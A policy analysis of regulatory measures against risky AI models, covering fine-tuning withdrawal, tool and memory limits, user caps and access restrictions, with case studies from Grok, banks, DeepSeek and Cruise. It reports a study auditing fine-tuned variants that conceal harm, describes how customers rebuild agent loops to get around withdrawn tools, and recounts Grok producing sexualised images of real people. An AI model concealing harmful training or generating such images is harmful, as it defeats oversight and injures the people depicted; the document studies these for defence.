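Egler and colleagues tried to catch this sort of concealment using Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor. It could inspect the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write code and run safety tests, and it then rated the risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless variants. When the risk threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of audits of harmless variants, the auditor with all its tools detected harmful variants in 56.2 per cent of audits, compared with 19.4 per cent for a standard safety test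 alone.

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 variants and ten are malicious. At those rates, the auditor would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about ten honest customers. One employee could review the sixteen flagged cases in a day or two, so the false alarms are manageable, but four or five malicious variants would still go into service. The test cases were difficult by design, since no single training example looked harmful, and a newer model might well make a better auditor. However, every variant tested came from supervised fine-tuning, so the rates are weak evidence about jobs that use a scoring rule.

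Letting only vetted customers fine-tune, as Microsoft does with GPT-5, deals with attackers more directly. It doesn't prevent accidents, because a reputable hospital can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals as easily as anyone else. But the hospital has no reason to hide the damage, so an ordinary safety test should find most of it. Vetting and compulsory testing each address a risk the other misses, so together they look like a better standing rule than full withdrawal. Withdrawal is better for the weeks after an inspection finds a serious fault, before the developer has set up either vetting or testing.

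### Customers and researchers who rely on it

Companies fine-tune because it can make a model much better at a narrow job. Training GPT-4o on expert demonstrations once produced the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers and accountants, said it expected a tuned Claude to give faster and more relevant results. Davevoutila of Microsoft wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

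Customers with fine-tuned models lose more when an order covers models already in use than when it only stops new training. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer running a business on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked whether the tuned model would stop working when Google retired the original, and whether any newer model could be tuned to replace it. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer worried about having wasted the money spent on training. Some customers could manage with a newer model and a longer prompt, but they would need time to test it. Unless a tuned model is dangerous, an order should let it run while its owner moves to a replacement.

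Safety researchers would find fine-tuning access harder to replace. Qi and colleagues tested their attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Egler and colleagues used the same service to make the variants for their auditor. Researchers can run similar experiments on open-weight models, but those won't show whether a particular company's screening works or how its models respond. An order could exempt approved researchers if they keep their variants out of public use and report their findings to the developer and the regulator.

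## Withdrawing tools and features

Much of what a model can do depends on the software around it, which an order against fine-tuning doesn't affect. A regulator can order the developer to withdraw parts of that software, such as a browser, a code runner or the model's memory of earlier steps. It can also order the developer to withdraw a whole function, such as image editing.

### How a model acts

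A language model produces text, so it can act only if another program carries out what the text requests. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The program sends the model the question and a list of available tools, and the model writes a request to search for fares. The program runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model reads the longer conversation and writes another request, perhaps to open a booking page. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a request.

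Engineers call the program around the model a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness sets which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how it manages its context, the text it can take in at once. When a long task fills the context, the harness has to drop or condense older material.

Developers host some tools themselves, usually a browser, a code runner that executes programs in a sealed-off space, and computer use, in which the model receives screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes. A developer can switch these tools off for everyone at once.

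Customers run other tools on their own machines. A hospital might describe its appointment system to the model through the API's tool-calling interface, which returns the model's requests in a fixed format that software can read. The hospital's software then makes the booking and sends back a confirmation. The developer can see the request and the confirmation but doesn't control what the hospital's software does in between. Computer use may be hosted or customer-run, depending on whose machine the model operates.

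### Rebuilding the loop

Customers can get around an order that withdraws only hosted tools. For example, a customer can tell the model to write each command it wants run on a line starting with the word RUN. A short program then finds those lines, executes the commands and pastes the output into the next prompt, so the developer's servers handle only ordinary text. A competent programmer could write a crude version in an afternoon or download a free toolkit that works better.

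Some loops built by outsiders have outperformed the developers' own models. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that tests AI reasoning with puzzles, reported in December that a loop the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 test, at a cost of $30 a puzzle. The best commercial model without such a loop scored 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 a puzzle.

Withdrawing hosted tools mainly stops people who use the app and cannot program. They would have to copy each command to their own computer and paste back the result, which is tedious for a few steps and hardly practical for hundreds. A skilled user only has to spend time setting up a program that does this automatically. Losing the hosted browser also makes attackers slightly easier to trace, because it visits websites from the developer's network addresses, while a private browser exposes the attacker's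 own address unless they hide it.

### What the surrounding software adds

The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by experiment, and scores well by using few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's standard set-up gives every model the same simple harness, in which the model has no tools and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. An adapted set-up uses memory features from the model's own developer.

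OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much memory matters. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two API settings, one that retains the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long conversation instead of dropping old messages. The model's score roughly tripled, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

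Later tests have compared stronger models in the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a September 2026 model, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the autumn's results for two more models. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit project, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its own harness.

| Model | Standard set-up | Fuller set-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
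| GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

The gains for OpenAI's models came from better memory, without a browser or code runner. An order listing only the obvious tools could therefore leave the most useful feature in place. Withdrawing memory also makes the model slower and more expensive to use. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra ran about 3.7 times faster with the adapted set-up, and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games both set-ups solved.

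A code runner can take the place of many narrower tools. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. An order that withdrew specialised tools but left the code runner would achieve little against a model that can write replacements for them.

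Newer models also manage better without the extra software. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent in the standard set-up in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 per cent in November. A limit on memory that would have severely weakened the July model would leave the November one fairly capable. Before relying on such a limit, a regulator should have someone test the restricted version, and repeat the test when the developer releases a new model.

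These results are for puzzle games, and the effect on hacking could be larger or smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but one score cannot show how much of the ability would remain without tools. To measure that, a regulator would need results for the same model attacking the same targets with text only, with a code runner, and with a full harness. In the simulated 32-step network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, a model restricted to text could not carry out even the first step itself, though it could still tell a person which command to type.

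### Limits that affect private loops

A private agent loop sends a request to the model on the developer's servers at every turn. Limits on those requests apply no matter who wrote the loop, so they restrict more than a ban on hosted tools does.

Withdrawing the tool-calling interface is probably the least useful of these limits. Customers could go back to having the model write its tool calls as marked lines of plain text, which their own software would read, though with more errors. A determined attacker would adapt, but a hospital's booking software would stop working that day. The developer would also lose a clear record of the actions each customer's model attempted. Capping the number of tool calls would be milder.

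Withdrawing retained reasoning is harder to get around, because the private reasoning never leaves the developer's servers in a form customers can read. But customers can build substitutes for it. Faisal describes a prize-winning method by Alexis Fox and co-authors that lets a model use code to search a complete history of what it has seen and done.

Shorter sessions and a smaller context similarly hamper work that requires the model to consider a lot of material at once, such as finding a flaw that depends on several distant parts of a large program. Customers can divide the work and save notes between sessions, though they will lose some accuracy. Dividing the work can also make misuse harder for filters to detect. Much of the burden would fall on lawyers who use the model to read long contracts.

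A cap on the request rate affects agents far more than people. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds makes 360 an hour. Under a cap of 60 an hour, the same work takes six times as long, while someone typing questions would rarely notice. The cap slows each customer, but limiting total use requires a separate ceiling. The cap also becomes weaker as models do more work per request.

Limits on parallel agents reduce the scale of misuse without slowing any single task. Someone who can run 500 agents at once can attack 500 companies in the time it takes to attack one. A limit of five would not affect most small businesses, but would hurt a software firm that divides its work among dozens of agents. The order could allow such firms a higher limit after an identity check. O'Brien and colleagues suggest restricting how many users a single running copy of a model can interact with, which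 would make it harder for one copy to coordinate activity across many accounts.

Limits on rate and on parallel use fail if one customer can open many accounts, as the companies distilling Claude did, so these limits need identity checks or another way to link accounts. Because agents can do damage quickly, some limits should also tighten automatically, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend for fast-moving failures. For example, an account whose tool calls suddenly rise tenfold could drop to a low cap until an employee reviews it.

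Customers can also replace the hosted model with an open-source one. A small open-source model that played by writing and running Python won ARC Prize's first 2026 milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3. An order to a developer of closed models has no effect on such a system.

### Grok's image editing

Withdrawing a function like image generation can work much better than withdrawing a browser, because customers can rebuild a loop from text but can't easily turn text into an image generator. This holds only if the developer withdraws the function everywhere, which X and xAI did not do when they restricted image editing by their chatbot, Grok, in January 2026.

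Grok has an account on X, Elon Musk's social network. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the account posted the result publicly. In late December, users increasingly asked it to undress women. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

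They conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of about three million. According to figures reproduced by The Decoder, its sample of 20,000 images included 12,995 sexualised ones, of which 101 probably showed children. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, found that simple requests were enough to produce such images, without a jailbreak.

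French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X introduced its limits during those two weeks.

| Date | New limit | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers could create or edit images on X | Editing by subscribers, and free use of the separate Grok app |
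| 14–15 January | Nobody could use the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing | Images in less revealing clothing, and sexual content on Grok's app and website |
| 14–15 January | X blocked users from generating such images of real people where the law forbids them | Generation in other places |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that after the first limit, the standalone app still made images for users without a subscription. PBS and DW quoted a later statement that applied the ban on edits to subscribers too.

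The volume of harmful images on X fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for their status, had made 22 per cent of the images before the first limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept to their earlier pace, the limit cut the number of images by more than three-quarters. The share showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from 53 per cent in late December to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. Together, these figures imply that such images fell by about 95 per cent, though this is a rough estimate from samples. Much of the fall in share came before, or just as, X announced the ban on edits, so X had probably begun filtering requests earlier.

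Restricting the feature to subscribers could protect people by reducing its use and, in theory, by making users easier to identify, since their credit card details were on file (Fortune, 2026). But anyone willing to pay could still use it to undress a stranger in an image, and AI Forensics complained that X had monetized the restriction. A limit that brings in new subscriptions puts very little pressure on the company to fix its safeguards.

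Reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes tests by nine Reuters reporters, who submitted photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. For 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate was due to a change to the system or to chance.

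ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so a reasonable condition for restoring the feature might be that Grok refuses a fixed set of prompts, submitted by independent testers, about as reliably as its competitors do. Malaysia and the Philippines instead lifted their blocks after X announced its changes. Regulators should not rely on a chatbot's description of its own limits either. Euronews (2026) reported that Grok, when prompted, said it could not reliably generate naked or half-naked images, while AI Forensics was still finding explicit images made with it.

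The limits covered X's public account much better than Grok's other products. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to produce sexual content in private. A narrowing order should therefore name the function, cover every product that provides it, and describe the harmful result more broadly than a list of garments would.

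The order should also require the deletion of existing images, because stopping new ones does not remove them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct addresses even after X removed the posts.

Software for making fake sexual images existed long before Grok added image editing. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fakes, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. But Grok put the function beside people's photographs on a large social network and posted the results publicly. Much of the risk it added came from that convenience and reach, so restricting the public account helped even though other tools remained.

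### Actions and advice

Withdrawing tools most directly reduces harm from a model's actions. A chatbot with no connection to a bank cannot send money by mistake. But if a company has given the model control of the company's database, switching off the developer's hosted browser doesn't protect that database. Narrower permissions, such as letting the model read records but not delete them, would protect it better. An order could require such permissions before the developer restores a tool.

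Limits on request rates and parallel agents also reduce the speed and scale of misuse. They can turn an automated campaign against thousands of companies into a slow one against a few, unless the attacker can spread it over many accounts.

These limits do little about dangerous advice. In the pathogen example, one answer of a few hundred words might contain everything a poisoner needs, and a cap of 60 requests an hour would still allow that answer and many follow-up questions. The model needs no tools because the person carries out the steps. Misleading health advice also reaches users as ordinary text. The regulator instead needs better filters and refusals, or tighter rules on who may use the model.

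Hacking falls between the two. A patient person could copy commands by hand through a 32-step attack on one company, but not on a thousand companies at once. Withdrawing tools therefore helps more against mass attacks than against a careful attack on a single hospital.

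## Capping the number of users and the volume of use

A user cap limits the number of users or the volume of use. It can restrict how many customers a developer takes on, which slowing each customer's agents does not do. The cap leaves the model unchanged, so everyone inside it gets the same answers as before.

### Counting users and use

A regulator can cap total users, new users, requests per user, or the total computing power devoted to serving users. A developer can comply with any one of these caps while use keeps growing in ways that cap doesn't cover.

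| Cap | What the developer counts | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Total users | Accounts that sent a request in the past 30 days | Use by each account |
| New users | Accounts that sent their first request this month | Use by existing accounts |
| Requests per user | Requests or tokens from each account, per hour or day | The number of accounts |
| Total computing | Tokens or processor time across all accounts | The number of users, if each does less |

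Counting accounts is a poor way to count users. One person can hold several accounts, and a single API account may serve a tutoring app with a million pupils. Identifying those pupils may require identity checks and data-sharing rules, as O'Brien and colleagues note. An order could require business customers to report their own monthly users. It could instead cap the number of products built on the model, which the developer can count itself, but one popular product may have more users than a thousand obscure ones.

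New users are easier to count because the developer records the date of every sign-up. An order can set a fine for each month the developer exceeds the limit. Business customers still need a separate rule. If a phone maker with an existing API account builds the model into its keyboard, the developer may gain 50 million users without recording a new customer.

Tokens are a better unit than requests for limiting each user's use. Correcting a sentence and searching a large program for flaws can each take one request, but the search may need thousands of times as much work.

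A developer can measure total computing in tokens or in chip-hours, the time its processors spend answering. An inspector can check chip-hours against a data centre's records. But developers keep finding ways to get more answers from the same chips, so a fixed cap on chip-hours allows more use over time. A cap on total computing also lets the developer decide whom to cut off. The developer will probably keep the customers who pay most and drop free users, regardless of which group poses more risk.

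### Rare catastrophes and everyday harm

How much a cap reduces risk depends on whether the harm comes from a few users or from many. Suppose each of N users has a probability q of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The expected number of catastrophes is then

expected number = N × q

The chance that a particular user does not cause one is 1 − q. If users act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so

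chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The table works this out for two values of q, chosen only as illustrations.

| Users | Expected number, if q is 1 in 10 million | Chance of at least one | Expected number, if q is 1 in 1 billion | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 50 | almost 100% | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 50 million | 5 | 99.3% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63.2% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
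| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

With q at one in ten million, shutting out nine users in ten prevents 45 of the 50 expected catastrophes. That is a large benefit, but it barely helps a regulator trying to avoid any catastrophe at all, because the chance of at least one is still 99.3 per cent. Reducing that chance to 50 per cent would take a cap of about 7 million users. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take a cap of about 100,000, which is close to a shutdown for almost everyone who used the model.

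A cap helps more when q is one in a billion. The expected number of catastrophes is then below one even before the cap, so the chance of a catastrophe falls roughly in line with the number of users. A moderate cap can therefore help only if a catastrophe was already fairly unlikely across the whole user base.

A model's record gives some idea of which case applies. Suppose it has served 500 million people for a year without a catastrophe. If q were above about one in 170 million, the chance of such a year would have been under 5 per cent. One in ten million is therefore too high an estimate for that model. The record is much less useful for a new model, or for an old one after somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

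Jailbreaks also undermine the assumption that users act independently, because one good jailbreak helps every attacker at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an effective jailbreak circulates this year, and that q is one in a million if it does and zero if it doesn't. On average q is still one in ten million, and 500 million users still produce an expected 50 catastrophes. But the chance of at least one is only 10 per cent, because none happens without the jailbreak. Cutting the service to 50 million users leaves that chance at 10 per cent, and cutting it to 1 million lowers it only to 6.3 per cent. When a shared weakness drives the risk, repairing that weakness reduces the risk far more than a cap does.

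A cap's effect is much simpler to predict when the harm is diffuse. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in 10,000 contains misleading health advice, people receive 100,000 misleading answers a day. A cap that halves the volume reduces that to 50,000.

A cap prevents fewer mistakes overall than it does on the capped chatbot, because people who cannot use one chatbot will often use another. Suppose a cap cuts a chatbot's mistakes from 100,000 a day to 50,000, but 60 per cent of the blocked questions go to a rival. If the rival makes mistakes at the same rate, the daily total falls only to 80,000. If it makes mistakes twice as often, the total rises to 110,000, which is worse than having no cap. Before capping a model because of its mistakes, a regulator should test the models that users are likely to switch to.

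### How attackers fare under a cap

Attackers are more likely than other people to keep or get a place under a cap, but the formula treats the cap as if it removed users at random. A student who finds a chatbot full will try a different one, while someone who needs that particular model for an attack will join the waiting list on the first day, sign up under twenty names, or go through a reseller, as the companies that distilled Claude did.

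Suppose the 500 million users include 500 would-be attackers, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe during the year, and everyone else is harmless. The expected number of catastrophes is again 50. The developer then cuts the service to 1 million users, or one in 500. If it chooses them at random, it admits one attacker on average, and the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5 per cent. If attackers are ten times as likely as other people to get a place, it admits ten on average, and the chance is 63 per cent.

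Assigning places by lottery would reduce the attackers' advantage, provided each person could enter only once. If a developer can keep only 1 million of its users, choosing them by screening would be even better.

A freeze on new users does even less, because attackers who already have accounts keep them. In the same example, a freeze at 500 million users leaves the expected number at 50. If the service would otherwise have grown to 600 million, the freeze prevents about ten more, but at least one catastrophe is almost certain either way. A freeze also makes existing accounts more valuable to resell, and announcing it in advance gives attackers time to sign up.

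A freeze on new accounts reduces exposure most when the fault lies in how the developer admits users. If its identity checks have stopped working, each new account adds risk that it would not add if opened a few months later, after the repair. Bank regulators have limited banks' growth in roughly that situation.

### Limits on a bank's new customers

On 5 October 2021, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, ordered N26, a bank that operates mainly through a phone app, to take on at most 50,000 new customers a month (*N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). BaFin blamed the bank's rapid growth for its weak management of computer systems and outside suppliers. It also capped the bank's mortgage-backed exposures at €500 million and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the repairs. A separate order in May had dealt with the bank's controls against money laundering.

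Sifted reported that N26 had been signing up 170,000 customers a month, so the cap cut sign-ups by about 70 per cent. BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 in December 2023 and, according to N26, removed it on 1 June 2024. Over the 32 months of the cap, the bank could add at most about 1.7 million customers, compared with about 5.4 million at its old pace.

BaFin said it restricted N26's growth so that the bank could put more resources into identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones. N26 says it spent more than €100 million on compliance and related staff and systems in the two years before the cap ended.

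The cap gave N26 time and a reason to spend money on fixing the bank, but it did not guarantee success, and the repairs did not fully last. A special audit in 2024, the year BaFin lifted the cap, found that N26 was still violating supervisory requirements. In December 2025 BaFin imposed new business restrictions and appointed another monitor, as Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reported. BaFin found serious deficiencies, particularly in risk management and the handling of complaints.

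The cap also reduced exposure to money laundering by making it harder for launderers to open accounts, but those who already had one could continue until the improved monitoring caught them. According to Verdict, N26 told existing customers that the limit would not affect them "at all".

The cap put far more pressure on N26 than the fines did. BaFin fined the bank €4.25 million in 2021 and €9.2 million in 2024. Valentin Stalf, one of N26's founders, said the restrictions had probably cost it "billions" of euros in lost growth, according to AML Intelligence. Stalf had an obvious interest in a high figure, and N26 recovered quickly. Finextra reported later in 2024 that the bank was signing up more than 200,000 customers a month and had made its first quarterly profit. But even a small fraction of a billion euros would exceed the two fines combined.

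### Protecting an overloaded system

India's central bank has restricted growth for a slightly different reason, to stop new customers from overloading systems that already failed too often. On 2 December 2020 it ordered HDFC Bank, the country's largest issuer of credit cards, to stop signing up new card customers and to halt launches under its Digital 2.0 programme. HDFC's online services had failed repeatedly over two years, most recently after a power failure at its main data centre.

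A journalist asked the governor of the Reserve Bank of India, Shaktikanta Das, whether such restrictions were a new way of disciplining banks in place of fines. Das replied that the choice depended on the case, and that HDFC Bank needed to strengthen its systems before it expanded further (Reserve Bank of India, 2020).

HDFC Bank said at the time that the order would not materially affect its overall business, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Bars HDFC Bank From Digital Launches, Sourcing New Credit Card Customers*. But Entrackr, using central bank data, reported that the bank's credit cards in use fell from 15.4 million in November 2020 to 14.8 million in June 2021, because some customers left and the bank could not replace them. Other banks, especially ICICI Bank, issued more cards in the meantime, according to BloombergQuint's *HDFC Bank Can Start Issuing Credit Cards Again As RBI Eases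 Restrictions*.

The central bank lifted the restrictions in two steps. It allowed new credit cards again on 17 August 2021, according to HDFC Bank's *Intimation under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2021), but kept the ban on digital launches. It lifted that ban in a letter of 11 March 2022, according to HDFC Bank's *RBI lifts restrictions on Digital 2.0*.

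HDFC Bank was slow to win back lost customers. Panda's *HDFC Bank partly recoups market share in credit card spends* puts the bank's share of Indian credit card spending at 30.67 per cent before the order. That share had fallen to about 26.5 per cent by August 2021 and had recovered only to 28.4 per cent by July 2022, nearly a year after the bank resumed issuing new cards.

The Reserve Bank of India issued a similar order against Kotak Mahindra Bank on 24 April 2024. According to its *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited under Section 35A* (2024), inspectors had found serious weaknesses in Kotak's computer security and disaster planning two years running, and Kotak's fixes were "inadequate, incorrect or not sustained". The order immediately barred Kotak from issuing new credit cards or signing up customers through its website and app. Existing customers kept their services,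 and the order did not stop branches from opening accounts.

The Kotak order was better designed than most, because it identified the channels under strain and set conditions for lifting the restrictions. Kotak had to commission an outside audit with the central bank's approval and fix every problem the auditor and the inspectors found. It hired Grant Thornton Bharat for the audit, according to Outlook Business' *Kotak Mahindra's Curbs Lifted*, and the central bank lifted the restrictions on 12 February 2025, less than ten months after imposing them.

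Each of the two Indian orders limited the growth in load on the bank's systems while the bank made repairs, but did not reduce the existing load. This was sensible for a system that worked most of the time, but one already failing every day would have needed a cut in existing use.

AI developers can run short of capacity in a similar way, for example when staff cannot keep up with the conversations that automated filters flag as suspicious. Suppose the filters flag 20,000 conversations a day and employees have time to read only 5,000, so three-quarters go unread. If the developer halves its volume, the filters flag 10,000 and employees read half. If the filters flag every dangerous conversation and an employee who reads one always stops the attack, the number of dangerous conversations that get through falls by two-thirds rather than half, because there are fewer of them and employees miss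 a smaller share. At a quarter of the original volume, employees could read every flagged conversation.

A cap can therefore lower q as well as N, which makes it more useful against rare catastrophes than the basic formula implies. This effect depends on good filters and on the developer keeping its reviewers when its revenue drops. An order could require the developer to keep its reviewers, and could raise the cap as the review team grows.

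### Suspending new downloads of DeepSeek

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found faults in how DeepSeek handled users' personal data. On 15 February 2025, at the regulator's recommendation, DeepSeek froze new downloads of its chatbot app from South Korean app stores. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still open the chatbot in a web browser. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

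The suspension protected few people directly. It did not affect the data of existing users, and new users could still reach the service through its website. It was probably more effective as pressure, since removal from the app stores is public and embarrassing, and DeepSeek changed its policy within about ten weeks. But losing new users in one mid-sized market cost DeepSeek much less than BaFin's cap cost N26, so DeepSeek may have acted quickly partly because the required changes cost little.

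Anyone could also run DeepSeek's open-weight models privately, but that mattered little here. The problem was what DeepSeek did with data on its own servers, and running a private copy sent it no data.

### Halving a robotaxi fleet

California has limited the total amount of activity, which none of the bank or app restrictions did. In August 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision* reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until the DMV finished its investigation and Cruise took corrective action. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

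A fleet of cars is much easier to count than a chatbot's users because each car has a number plate. Half as many cars on the same streets should cause roughly half as many accidents, so the request reduced exposure immediately, which a freeze on new cars would not have done.

Cruise still had a serious accident after its fleet was reduced. On 2 October, one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Running fewer cars had made such an accident less likely, but it did not change how a car would behave when one happened.

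On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons, that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason also matters for caps, because a regulator has to set a cap from some estimate of the risk. If the company supplied misleading evidence for that estimate, the cap may be far too high.

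Cruise's limits also depended on two regulators with overlapping powers over driverless cars, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). San Francisco had asked the commission to require proof of safety before letting companies expand. When the DMV suspended Cruise, the city was still asking the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

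The DMV got the smaller fleet by requesting it. Its statement on the suspension mentions only powers to suspend or revoke a permit when there is an unreasonable risk to the public. State rules adopted on 28 April 2026 now set out measures between a request and a suspension. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the department's new enforcement tools.

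The California DMV's rules let the department restrict a self-driving car company when a fault doesn't call for full suspension. It can cut the number of cars operating in a particular area, shorten their hours, or require a person to ride in each one. The department normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard. It must lift the restriction once the company has submitted data showing how it dealt with the fault and the department is satisfied.

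An AI regulator could borrow most of this. It could cap use of only the product with the fault, such as a companion app for teenagers, and leave the developer's other services alone. If the regulator had to lift the cap once the fault was fixed, the developer would have a reason to fix it quickly. Thirty days' notice would suit a slow, diffuse harm but would be far too long for a working jailbreak. The equivalent of putting a person in the car would be having an employee approve each risky action, which is practical for a few hundred agents but not for 50 million conversations.

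## Restricting who may use a model

Instead of capping the number of users, an order can specify who may or may not use the model. Such an order may hardly change total use.

### Lists and rules

A blocklist shuts out named users and admits everyone else. It suits cases where the offenders are already known, such as the companies that distilled Claude, but it doesn't stop an attacker nobody has noticed yet. Developers also restrict customers on their own initiative. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes secure logins, reports that OpenAI is tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

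An approved list gives access only to named users. It keeps out unknown attackers, but also honest people the developer hasn't had time to approve.

A rule based on a characteristic, such as age or nationality, can cover millions of people without naming any of them. The developer then has to find out which users have that characteristic, and some characteristics are much easier to check than others.

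| Restriction | What the developer can check | A common way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Name, payment card, device | A new account in another name |
| Approved list | The login of an approved user | A stolen or borrowed account |
| Place | Internet address, billing country | A virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location |
| Age | Stated birth date, patterns of use, an ID or selfie | A parent's account |
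| Nationality | A passport | A friend or front company of the right nationality |
| Profession | Employer, certificates, published work | A real professional with bad intentions |

Business accounts complicate these checks as much as they complicate counting users. An order can require a business customer to check its own staff, but the developer then has to trust the customer to do so carefully.

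### Lowering the share of attackers

Suppose again that a model's 500 million users include 500 would-be attackers, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. A cap that removes nine users in ten at random leaves about 50 attackers. They still make up one user in a million, so the cap lowers their number only by shrinking the whole service.

A screen lowers their share. If A attackers and H harmless people apply, and the screen misses a fraction m of the attackers and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the harmless people, then

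share of attackers among those admitted = mA / (mA + (1 − f)H)

With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false rejection rate of 2 per cent, the screen admits 50 attackers and about 490 million harmless people, so roughly one user in 9.8 million is an attacker. It admits as many attackers as the cap did but turns away 10 million harmless people instead of 450 million.

With fifty attackers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 99.3 per cent, the same as under the cap. A miss rate of 1 per cent would reduce it to 39.4 per cent, and a miss rate of 0.1 per cent to 4.9 per cent. Few checks on strangers are likely to be that good, so a regulator worried about catastrophes would do better to combine a screen with a cap. If the developer admits 1 million people at random from those who pass a screen with a 10 per cent miss rate, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per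 cent for the same cap without a screen.

These figures hold only if each attacker applies once. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of being approved each time has a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once if they apply ten times under different names, unless the developer links the applications. The developer also needs a way to estimate the miss rate, since it may not find out about the attackers it approves. It could pay testers to apply with false papers and count how many get in.

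### Italy's block on ChatGPT

A user's location is the easiest characteristic to check, because an IP address usually reveals the country. Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

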